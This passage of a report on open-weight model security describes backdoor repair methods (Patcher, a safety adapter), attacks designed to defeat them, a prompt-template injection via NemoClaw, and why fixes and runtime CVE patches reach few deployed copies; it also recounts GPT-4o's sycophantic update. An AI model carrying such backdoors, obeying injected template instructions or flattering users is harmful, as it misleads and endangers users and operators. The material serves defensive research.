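Gao and colleagues designed Patcher for cases where a user has seen a model give one unsafe answer and nobody knows why. The repairer needs the prompt, the answer, the model's weights, and a small set of trusted examples (the team used 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts). The repairer does not need the poisoned training data or a clean copy of the model.

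Patcher begins by looking for the part of the prompt that caused the answer. If $x$ is the prompt, $r_1, \dots, r_M$ are the tokens of the unsafe answer, and $\theta_0$ stands for the model's current weights, it calculates

$$L_{\text{loc}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_{\theta_0}(r_j \mid x, r_{<j}).$$

Here $r_{<j}$ means the answer's tokens before $r_j$. The total is low when the model considers the unsafe answer likely. Inside the model, a list of numbers called an embedding, $e_i$, represents each prompt token. Patcher gives each token the score

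$$S_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L_{\text{loc}} \rVert_2,$$

which measures how much a tiny change to that token's embedding would affect the probability of the unsafe answer. A standard clustering method, k-means, then divides the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The high-scoring group is the suspected trigger, so the repairer doesn't have to guess its length.

Next, Patcher inserts the suspected trigger at varying positions in the harmful prompts and pairs each one with a refusal. It also pairs the same prompts without the trigger with refusals. It fine-tunes the model to reduce

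$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + L_{\text{KL-harm}}(\theta) + L_{\text{KL-safe}}(\theta).$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmful prompts, with or without the trigger. The other two use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalise drift from the original model's behaviour, one on harmful prompts without the trigger and the other on harmless prompts.

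On one task, Patcher found 91% to 97% of the trigger's tokens, and 82% to 89% of the tokens it flagged belonged to the trigger. After repair, none of the 20 Llama backdoors worked more than 5% of the time, and accuracy on the users' own tasks fell by at most 5 points. Repairing a model with 32 billion weights took about 23 minutes on four high-end graphics processors.

The fine-tuning needs both the prompts containing the trigger and the drift penalties. When the team left out the prompts, the backdoors still worked at least 88% of the time. When it left out the penalties, the backdoors disappeared, but accuracy on a test with two possible answers fell to 49%, no better than guessing.

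The team also tested five attacks designed to defeat Patcher. The attackers moved the trigger around the prompt, broke it up with symbols, used a type of scenario as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase, limited the backdoor to one kind of harmful request, or combined two triggers. Patcher cut the success rate of each attack to 2% or less. The last test was fairly favorable to Patcher because the reported prompt contained both triggers, and the repair still took two rounds. Patcher might miss a trigger that does not appear in any report.

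Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker can poison the fine-tuning data but does not control the training. They do not claim that Patcher can handle backdoors inserted by editing weights. They used AI models, with no human check, to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

The main practical limitation is that somebody has to notice a failure and keep the prompt. That is plausible when a customer-service assistant gives an obviously harmful answer, but much less likely when a coding assistant inserts a subtle flaw, or when an agent leaks a password and then answers the question normally, as JFrog's backdoored model did. Records of an agent's complete prompts and tool requests would give a repairer a starting point.

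### An adapter for weakened safeguards

The weakening of refusals by ordinary fine-tuning matters to a company that builds a public assistant on someone else's fine-tune. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, offer a repair that works without training each derivative again. They compare how the original developer's model processes harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a safety direction $v$. The adapter then adds

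$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

to selected weight matrices. This strengthens what each matrix already contributes along $v$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the setting for the smaller models, the contribution grows by 20%. Someone can make one adapter for each original model and use it on any derivative with the same architecture, and can remove it if it causes problems.

Han and Takahashi tested the adapter on models that other people had published on Hugging Face. The table gives the average change in points on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

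| Original model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 derivatives) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 derivatives) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4 derivatives) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4 derivatives) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

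The adapter made the models safer on average, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests, especially the largest models. Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives got worse overall. For one of them, calculating the safety direction from different harmless prompts changed an average loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5.

Small differences in these scores mean little because the three AI judges that graded the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on a single judge sometimes changed a measured gain in safety to a measured loss. The prompts used to make the adapter came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the adapter might work less well on other requests.

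Han and Takahashi did not test the repaired model against attackers who search for prompts that defeat it or who can change its weights. They warn that someone could reverse the adapter to weaken a model's refusals. They designed the adapter for safeguards that fine-tuning has weakened, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In theory, a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

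Their simplest example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some limit $n$ as a clock does at 12. Suppose it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants $x + y$ can pick a random number $u$ and calculate

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

If all three steps are right, $u$ cancels and the result is $x + y$. Each step has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the whole calculation is right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be correct after enough repetitions. This works even if $P$ always gets $x + y$ wrong when given $x$ and $y$ directly, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs are bad.

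Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to machine-learning models. If the correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, for example, a defender can work out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to one particular input gains almost nothing. The paper proves similar results for polynomial formulas and for some classifiers with yes-or-no answers. The defender can do this by querying the model, without seeing its weights.

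All these proofs depend on a known pattern in the correct answers, and the paper shows that no such method can work without assumptions about the data. There is no known formula for working out the right reply to one customer's email from a model's replies to random other emails. The result therefore doesn't provide a way to clean a chatbot or coding assistant, but it shows that some undetectable backdoors can be neutralised.

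### Which flaws people can repair today

Backdoors with known triggers are the easiest to repair. Anyone with the weights, suitable test prompts and a few graphics processors can attempt it, including a hosting company or a university group. If the trigger is unknown but someone has saved a prompt that set it off, Patcher may be enough. The same people can partly restore weakened safeguards with an adapter, or retrain a model on topics where they know it is slanted, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1. Retraining from scratch is realistic only for a developer with the training data and a large budget. When nobody has noticed anything wrong, a user can try planting a backdoor and removing it, but has no reliable way to confirm that this also removed any hidden backdoor.

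Testers should check a repair with prompts that were not used to make it, and should place the trigger in different settings, including code and tool use. Kim and colleagues' first repair would have looked completely successful if they had tested only ordinary conversation. Testers should also compare the original and repaired models on everyday tasks, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. If users will run a quantized copy, testers should repeat these tests on it, because compression can bring back behaviour that retraining had suppressed.

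A backdoor that never works in testing may still work occasionally. If it fails in all of $n$ independent trials, its true success rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. After two hundred failures in a row, the rate is below roughly 1.5% at the same confidence level, but only for prompts like the ones in the test. An attacker who can send an agent thousands of triggered messages could still succeed with a backdoor that works 1% of the time.

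## Why fixes do not reach copies already downloaded

After a developer has fixed a flaw in its open-weight model and thoroughly tested the fix, it can publish the corrected version but cannot make other people install it.

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw a faulty version without users' cooperation. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post of 29 April in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that all free users were back on an earlier version and that he hoped paying users would be later that day. None of ChatGPT's roughly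 500 million users had to install anything.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was still testing fixes at that point, but it could already protect users by going back to an older version. A provider can also filter a hosted model's answers while it works on a fix. Zingg and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce such a filter on copies that people run themselves.

OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in this way. The model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues described it. Deleting the files from OpenAI's page would have kept some new users from getting the model, but people who already had copies could have posted them elsewhere.

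The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt updates. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), likewise found no way to "ensure that all existing copies receive safety updates". A developer can publish a fix for a flaw found after release, and some users will install it, but many other people may have to act before it reaches existing copies. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) therefore overstates the problem when it describes such flaws as impossible to fix retrospectively.

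### From a corrected model to a corrected copy

If the developer of an open-weight model corrects it and replaces the old files under the same name, software that always fetches the latest version will get the new weights at its next download, but software that uses a saved copy or a pinned version will not. Pinning protected some users from the malicious template that Mir2k added later, but it would also keep out a genuine fix. If the developer uploads the corrected model under a new name, users will get it only if they change the name in their own software.

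Users also have to hear about the flaw, and the developer doesn't know who most of them are. For ordinary software, tools such as npm audit and Dependabot can compare a program's components with a database of known flaws and alert the programmer automatically. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) finds that equivalent tools for models either don't exist or are still immature. A programmer whose code loads a model with a known flaw normally gets no warning.

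Anyone who fine-tuned the flawed model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected one. This takes the original fine-tuning data, the settings and some computing power, and they may no longer have all three. Some fine-tunes were student projects or one-off contracts, and nobody maintains them. Even those who can do this may hesitate, because the new version will not behave exactly like the old one and users may complain. Someone who merged several models has to wait for a corrected version of each affected model before merging them again.

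Next, somebody has to quantize the new fine-tune. This usually takes much less computation than fine-tuning, but it may not happen. In 2024 the maintainers of llama.cpp fixed a fault in the software that converts models to GGUF. Files converted before the fix lack a label that specifies how to split text into tokens, so the runtime uses a default that the maintainers called wrong "in almost all cases". Correcting a file requires converting the model again but not training it.

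Two years later, *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) checked 305 files in Ollama's official model library, all versions of models that can write code, and found the label still missing from 26. Fourteen of the 26 worked in a short programming test. The other 12, all versions of one small DeepSeek coding model, solved between one and six of 15 easy tasks, though Patodiya could not establish that the missing label caused the failures.

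Seven other files in the library each solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya downloaded five of them again in October 2026, two months after the first test, and found that Ollama was still distributing the same files. When Patodiya compressed one of the models again with an extra calibration step, its score rose from 0 to at least 106. One of the five files was also on Hugging Face under three unrelated names. Two of those were exact copies, and the third had the same weights but a different hash. Replacing the file on Ollama would not have changed the three on Hugging Face.

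These faults affected quality and did not come from an attack. But a security fix would have to reach users the same way, and reconverting a file is one of the easiest steps in that process.

Once a corrected 4-bit file exists, the company has to test it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that fine-tuning can bring back flaws the original developer had fixed. Quantization can do the same, as it did in Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek-R1. The company therefore cannot rely on the developer's tests. It also has to check that the assistant still does its ordinary job, then replace the file on every machine that has a copy. Some of those machines may be offline or belong to customers.

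A fix that people can add directly to a derivative model would avoid much of this work. Han and Takahashi's safety adapter is an example, but it only strengthens refusals.

### How few copies a fix might reach

Nobody seems to have measured what share of a model's derivatives receive a fix made to the original. A simple calculation shows why the share could be small. Suppose every copy in use depends on three people: a fine-tuner, a quantizer and whoever installs the result. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the shares of people at each step who redo their work when they receive a corrected version. If everyone at a given step supplies the same number of copies, and people who update are no more likely than others to have users who update, the share of final copies with the fix is

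$$p_1\,p_2\,p_3.$$

If 30% of maintainers rebuild at each of the three steps, the fix would reach $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$, or 2.7%, of final copies. To reach half of them, about 79% of maintainers at each step would have to rebuild. The delays also add up, since the quantizer cannot start until the fine-tuner has finished.

Real supply chains are less even, which can help fixes spread. Suppose one popular quantizer supplies 60% of the copies and always rebuilds, while 30% of the others do. Then the fix gets past that step for 72% of copies instead of 30%. The final share more than doubles, to about 6.5%, but stays low because most of the fine-tuners and installers have not acted.

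### Old models stay in use

*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examines how programmers manage the models their software uses. The study compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source projects on GitHub. Projects had added, removed or replaced a model in 14.4% of the pairs and had changed a software library in 38.1%.

When programmers changed models, they mostly added more. Additions made up 88.6% of the 1,426 changes, removals 8.3% and replacements 3.1%. By contrast, 38.9% of library changes were updates to a newer version of the same library. The study has no matching category for models, so it could have missed projects that loaded newer files under an unchanged name. A project that keeps an old model is also not necessarily running a flawed one. But there is little evidence in these figures that programmers routinely replace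 models the way they update libraries.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues sorted the reasons programmers gave for changing models into five broad groups, such as adding new functions and improving performance. Security was not one of the five. Programmers documented only 37.9% of model changes, compared with 66.7% of a sample of library changes, so someone who takes over a project may struggle to find out which model it uses and why. The study recommends that hubs standardise how developers number and describe versions, which would at least let a program detect that a newer version exists.

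Nguyen and colleagues started with a list of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its scans of Hugging Face as of January 2026. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and used Hugging Face's records to find derivatives and applications.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Number found |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub project | 3,757 (22.1%) |
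| GitHub projects that named one or more | 5,040 |
| Software packages from projects that named one | 185 |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 1,239 |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419 |

These are not counts of victims, because a model's name in a project's code does not prove that anyone ran that code. A programmer may also have added the name before the scanner flagged the model. The most frequently named model was one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Most of the flags also seem to concern unsafe files, such as pickle files that can run code, rather than behaviour hidden in the weights. Of 289 flagged models whose use in code the team examined more closely, 237 were flagged for unsafe loading, 59 for risky operations while the model runs, and none for a backdoor. However, the search could not detect uses in private code or in programs that assemble a model's name only as they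 run.

The closer examination found 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to the flagged problem. In all but one, the code used a loading function that had no safeguard against the problem, or it omitted or disabled an available safeguard. Some of this code may be safer than it looks, because recent versions of PyTorch block dangerous pickle files by default. None of the common coding patterns the team identified checked the model's hash or origin.

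One model that classifies text as positive or negative had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. The scanner had flagged its pickle file. Only four of its 24 fine-tuned derivatives used the safer safetensors format. This is evidence that developers still use older formats, but it does not show that the other 20 derivatives contain malicious code. Saving a fine-tuned model normally creates a new file, so code hidden in the original file would not automatically be in the new one. A flaw in the weights can carry over, however, because fine-tuning starts from those weights.

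### Flaws inherited from the original model

Attackers who cannot download a company's privately fine-tuned model can still download the public model it was built from and practise on that. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) examines this risk in models that process both images and text. Images designed to make the original model ignore its safeguards often failed on fully fine-tuned versions. The researchers then used only the original model to design images that also worked on fine-tuned versions.

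A derivative model that resists a known attack on its parent may still have the underlying weakness. Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning, as many of those Kim and colleagues planted did.

The 2026 safety report describes developers who build on an open-weight model as inheriting its flaws. A correction that the original developer makes in June does not reach a derivative made in May, because the two models' weights are not linked.

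### Who gains from installing a fix

An operator whose agent leaks the operator's own passwords has an obvious reason to install a fix. Operators have less reason when the flaw harms someone else. If a coding assistant writes insecure code, the people at risk may be the customers of the company using it. If a shop's assistant favours one supplier's products, shoppers get worse advice while the shop may earn more. In both cases the operator pays to test and install the new version, and the people it would protect may not know the flaw exists.

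The fix can also make the model worse at the operator's work, so an operator who has never seen the flaw occur might decide not to apply it.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* contrasts safety updates to models with ordinary software patches. A patch usually protects the person who installs it and may improve the program too. A safety update often stops a model from doing something it could do before, so users who valued that ability have a reason to keep the old version, and sometimes to keep quiet about its flaws. This argument is convincing for restrictions on what a model will produce, but much less so for backdoors, because removing a backdoor takes away nothing an honest user wants.

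People don't always install a patch, even when it would clearly benefit them. According to the same paper, developers who build on open-source software fail to install patches more often than not, even when the licence requires it. Many people don't know that their software is out of date or that a patch exists. Others find that the new version doesn't work with the rest of their system.

Attackers can also learn from an announced fix what to look for in copies that nobody has updated. They can keep the old version, practise on it offline, and then target people who still run it. The paper cites Shevlane and Dafoe, who say that whether publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how hard it is to spread a fix. They reason that publishing software flaws usually helps defenders more, because patches are fairly easy to write, usually solve the whole problem and can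 spread through automatic updates. They tentatively conclude that AI models will increasingly favour attackers.

Programs such as web browsers commonly update automatically, but components that programmers have built into other software do so much less often. An open-weight model is closer to a component, so the difference between how fixes reach models and how they reach other software may be smaller than a comparison with browsers suggests. However, fixes for models are harder to make and often incomplete.

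### Reasons to want a copy that does not change

The GPT-4o episode is also an argument for downloaded models, because an update caused the problem. OpenAI could reverse the change within days, but it had imposed it on everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Someone running a downloaded model would not have had the update unless they installed it.

Researchers especially need models that stay the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that GPT-4o had three dated versions, and that the default could change whenever OpenAI released another. Two researchers who reported results for "GPT-4o" might therefore have tested different models. When a company retires a hosted model, nobody can repeat experiments on it. Published weights can provide a stable version, but the developer can still replace or delete the files, so researchers who want their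 experiments to be repeatable should keep a copy and record its hash.

Businesses have similar reasons. A hospital that has spent months testing a model on its own medical notes would not want the model to change overnight, even if the new version were better on average. It would have to repeat at least some of the tests before relying on the model again.

Hosted providers could offer some of the same stability. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for judging how openly they handle changes. Does the provider's list of changes cover the chatbot, or only the version that programmers use? How many days' notice do customers get before the provider withdraws a model? Can they use the old and new versions side by side for a while? Does the provider repeat its safety tests after an update and publish the results? A provider that did well on these questions would give customers time to prepare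 for a change and could still withdraw a dangerous version quickly.

Someone who runs a downloaded model can manage updates in much the same way, but has to do the work themselves. They need to record which file they use, its hash and the model it came from, so they can tell whether a newly announced flaw affects them. They can then run the old and corrected versions on the same prompts, switch if the fix works, and go back if it causes new problems. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had to wait for OpenAI to do that for them.

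## Unpatched flaws in the software that runs open models

Someone who keeps the same model for years still has to update the software that loads and runs it. The maintainers of runtimes such as Ollama and llama.cpp, and of libraries such as Transformers, can usually fix a security flaw by publishing a new version, without changing any model's weights. The flaw can get a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software flaws, and a severity score out of 10. Tools such as Dependabot can then alert affected companies.

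Each company still has to install the new version on its own machines. Until it does, an attacker who exploits the flaw may be able to read files on those machines or take them over, whatever the model's weights contain.

### A loading flaw in Transformers

The Transformers flaw that let a malicious configuration file run code even with `trust_remote_code` off had several causes, which its discoverers describe in Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection*. The library copied nearly every setting in a model's configuration file into its own internal settings, including private ones that outsiders were not supposed to control. One private setting could name a kernel, which is fast code for graphics chips, for the library to download from Hugging Face and run without asking the user, whichever account had published it. Hugging Face's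 programmers had protected the public version of this setting but not the private one.

The attacker's code ran with the user's permissions, so it could have copied cloud passwords, login keys and company data. The model would have loaded normally, with no warning.

Hugging Face introduced the flaw on 29 August 2025. Pluto reported it on 23 February 2026 through a bug-bounty site, where an automated system closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024. Pluto then contacted Hugging Face by another route, and the company released a corrected version, 5.3.0, on 4 March. The repair was fast, but the release notes mentioned only "a security vulnerability" among routine changes to kernels. The CVE entry appeared on 24 May, and SiliconANGLE covered Pluto's full disclosure on 4 June.

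Downloads of corrected versions overtook those of vulnerable ones on 5 April. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of downloads, or 7 to 8 million a week. Some of these downloads probably came from automated systems reinstalling a version that a programmer had pinned long before.

Pluto counts 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, but far fewer people were at risk because the attack also required an optional package for kernels, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto says this package is most common on servers with graphics chips, which tend to hold the most valuable data. That seems fair, but Pluto reports no attacks that used the flaw.

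Other flaws have weakened the same kind of protection. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) describes one in Transformers 5.2.0 that let a LightGlue model's configuration file override the user's choice to keep `trust_remote_code` off. In April 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in PyTorch that let a model file run code even when the user had asked to load only weights. Users can limit the damage from future flaws by loading unfamiliar models in a container that holds no passwords and cannot reach the internet.

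Sometimes a flaw becomes public before there is a fix. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers GLM4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution* (2025) describes a Transformers flaw that the Initiative's researchers submitted to a bug-bounty programme on 9 December 2025. The programme rejected the report the next day as out of scope. The Initiative published the flaw on 18 December, and the only protection it could suggest was restricting use of the product.

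### A memory leak in Ollama

Ollama runs a server that lets other programs send prompts and add or convert models. Before version 0.17.1, this server did not check the tensor sizes listed in a GGUF file. Borecraft's *Ollama CVE-2026-7482 guide* explains that if a file listed a size larger than the data it contained, Ollama read neighbouring memory while quantizing the model and saved the contents in the new model file. An attacker who could reach the server could then obtain that file without a password.

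Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, named it in *Bleeding Llama* (2026). The stolen memory could include users' messages, an application's instructions, and environment variables, which are settings where programmers often keep passwords and keys.

According to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026. On 25 February, Ollama shared a fix and asked Cyera's researcher to apply for a CVE number. The researcher warned the next day that people running Ollama would remain exposed if the new version was not labelled as a security update. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, did not answer requests sent on 2 and 26 March. Another organisation, Echo, assigned a number at the end of April, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) shows that the entry became public on 4 May. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability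 database, lists exploitation as "none".

The handling of a llama.cpp flaw in November 2026 went much more smoothly. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the flaw was in an optional component that spreads a model's work across several machines. The component skipped a size check when it copied an empty tensor, so the copy could overwrite memory it should not. An attacker who could reach the component could crash the server or run code on it. The security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw two days after the fix came out.

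| Flaw | Fix released | Public CVE entry or disclosure | Days in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | 4 March 2026 | 24 May 2026 | 81 |
| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | 25 February 2026 | 4 May 2026 | 68 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | 24 November 2026 | 26 November 2026 | 2 |

A short delay can help users, because some will update before most attackers hear about the flaw. But all three programs are open source, so an attacker can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Hugging Face's programmers titled their change "Fix kernels security issue" two days before releasing it. Delays of two or three months therefore seem hard to defend, since they kept the warning from users much more effectively than from attackers.

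Automatic updates make the warning less important. According to threatroad's *Bleeding Llama*, Ollama has them on by default, which brings its maker closer to being a central update authority than any model developer is. But Borecraft notes that Ollama's Windows updater itself had unpatched flaws in May, and scans show that many old copies of Ollama are still in use.

### Counting exposed servers

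An attacker on the internet can use the Ollama flaw directly only if the server accepts outside connections. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so it has no login. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Ollama's own example for Docker, which runs software in containers, opens the server to other machines. Docker also routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall, so an owner who used ufw to block outside connections would wrongly believe the server was closed.

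Researchers find such servers by looking for internet addresses that respond on the port, or numbered channel, that a runtime normally uses. Cisco's *Detecting exposed LLM servers* describes checking the reply for text that identifies the software. On 10 November 2026, Rapid7 asked open Ollama servers for their lists of models. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers (54.8%) had entries apparently left by strangers. On 1,817 servers, somebody had loaded a model from a numerical address instead of a named site.

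Some of the strangers clearly wanted more than free computing. On 55 servers, the model names contained disguised paths to sensitive files, such as password files and cloud settings. The technique resembles an attack on Probllama, a 2024 flaw in Ollama. Rapid7 does not know whether anyone obtained the files or which versions of Ollama the servers were running. Some entries dated from June, so the servers' owners had apparently not noticed them in five months.

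GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* is separate evidence that attackers look for these machines. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the security company recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers. In one campaign, the attackers tried to make the servers connect to machines they controlled. Each session is only an attempted attack, and one attacker can produce thousands of sessions.

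Few of the servers that scanners find require a login. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a login at the web level. Scanners miss the best-protected servers, which sit behind a firewall or on a private network, so the 2% figure doesn't apply to model servers in general.

Fewer scans record software versions. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 exposed servers in February, and roughly 1,000 of them, about 8%, were still vulnerable to Probllama, a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a server. Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama instances exposed to the internet* found that about 7% of an undated sample of 4,400, apparently from 2025, ran the latest version. That is weaker evidence of risk, since an outdated version may have no serious flaw.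 Neither scan measured how many servers still have the 2026 memory leak.

The most complete data on which versions people run comes from a related product, n8n, which connects AI models to other services and stores the passwords for them. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) describes a Censys scan that could read the version on 89% of 113,926 exposed n8n servers. Of the servers with a readable version, 76% had at least one recent critical flaw. The rate may be similar for Ollama servers, but nobody has shown that it is.

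Estimates of how many Ollama servers are exposed differ enormously:

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open servers | 7,675 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Exposed servers | 12,269 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Estimated servers facing the internet | About 300,000 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Over 293 days | Every different host seen at least once | 175,108 |

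How long the count ran explains part of the difference. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, recorded 36% of its hosts only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Many hosts were on home or office internet connections, whose addresses can change, so the total may count some computers more than once. It may also include decoys like GreyNoise's.

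Counts of exposed servers also depend on the search tool. For *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a query on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The query had found 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025, and in April 2026 it found more than 25,000. The author thinks exposure really has grown, but acknowledges that Shodan had also become better at recognising Ollama. The increase is therefore poor evidence of how fast exposure is growing.

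A scan also cannot reliably identify a server's owner, which makes it hard to warn the people responsible. SentinelLABS could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of its data, depending on the method. Attackers could gain more than free computing, since more than 48% of the hosts advertised that their models could use tools.

### One flaw in several products

Many people run Ollama or llama.cpp without choosing to, because another product installs it. In August 2026, *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, a package for running AI agents. One way of setting it up on Windows opened its Ollama server to other machines without adding a login. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) explains that a malicious web page could then reach the server through the user's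 browser and insert hidden instructions into a model's chat template. The instructions would remain for every later conversation and would not be visible to the agent software.

Oasis Security discovered the flaw, and NVIDIA released a patch, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). Ollama's normal setting had been safe, so updating Ollama would not have protected users until they also updated NemoClaw. Anyone whose template an attacker had already rewritten would presumably still have to replace it.

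Copied code causes a similar delay. The November llama.cpp flaw affected builds b11450 to b12657. Suppose a chat program included one of these builds, along with the faulty optional component. Installing the corrected llama.cpp separately would not repair the copy inside the chat program. The program's maker would have to add the new code, test it and publish a release, which each user would then have to install. If the maker had pasted in the code without listing llama.cpp as a component, tools that match component names against the CVE catalogue would probably miss the flaw. If the maker had also modified the code, the original fix might not apply. Programs that left out the optional component would not have been affected, but their users might not know that.

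SentinelLABS worries about uniformity for the same reason. It found one 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, on 48% of the hosts it identified, so a flaw in how runtimes handle that format could affect nearly half of them at once. The risk is plausible, but SentinelLABS does not report such a flaw.

### One operator or thousands

The provider of a hosted model can patch the software that runs it for every customer at once, just as it can replace the model. But a flaw that leaks memory, like Ollama's, could expose many companies' messages on a provider's servers, rather than only one company's messages on its own server.

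Suppose 1,000 companies each run their own model, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in every year. On average, attackers break into 10 of them a year. If all 1,000 instead used one provider with the same 1% chance, the average would still be 10 a year, but all of them would be exposed at once, about once a century. The provider reduces the average harm only if it is less likely to be broken into than a typical company. Fast patching lowers its risk, but holding 1,000 companies' data makes it a more attractive target.

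A company with nobody to maintain a server can leave the patching to a hosting company, but its messages will then pass through the host's machines. It can still move the same open weights elsewhere later.

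## Who can warn users, withdraw models or issue fixes

OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update because it ran every copy of the model in ChatGPT. For an open-weight model, several parties can each do part of that work.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its training data and the reports people send it | Its own files and licence terms | Downloaded copies and other people's derivatives |
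| Model hub | Uploads, accounts and download counts | Whether a repository stays online, and the warnings on its page | Users' machines and other sites |
| Runtime maker | Bug reports and its own source code | How the software loads and runs a model | Machines that don't update, and flaws in the weights |
| Cloud host | Which models its customers run on its service | The copies and filters on its own servers | Everyone else's servers |
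| Vulnerability database | The reports people submit | Its own entries | It relies on others to act |
| Deploying organisation | Its own prompts, logs and tool requests | Its own copy and what its agents may do | Its own systems |
| Regulator | What companies have to disclose, and what it investigates | Companies' behaviour, through orders and fines | Anonymous uploaders, foreign companies and existing copies |

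The party that notices a flaw often can't fix it. A company whose AI agent leaks a password may be the first to suspect a backdoor, but the developer knows most about how to retrain the model, and the hub that hosts it has the best list of models derived from it.

Runtime makers have one advantage over the others: their software opens the file the user has, wherever it came from. A runtime could compare the file's hash with a list of known malicious models, much as browsers warn people about dangerous websites. This would have caught the malicious model that was still in Ollama's library after Hugging Face had disabled the original, because the two files were identical. It would miss a copy with even one changed weight.

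### What a hub can do

Hugging Face comes closest to being a central authority because so many people download models through it. It can scan every upload and show the results on the model's page. But a program that fetches a model by name doesn't display that page, so its user may never see a warning posted there. Disabling the repository is more effective because the next download fails and the user has to find out why.

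Copies that people have already downloaded stay in use after a model is withdrawn. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that stopping downloads can still slow a harmful model's spread, and that a developer can make the model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

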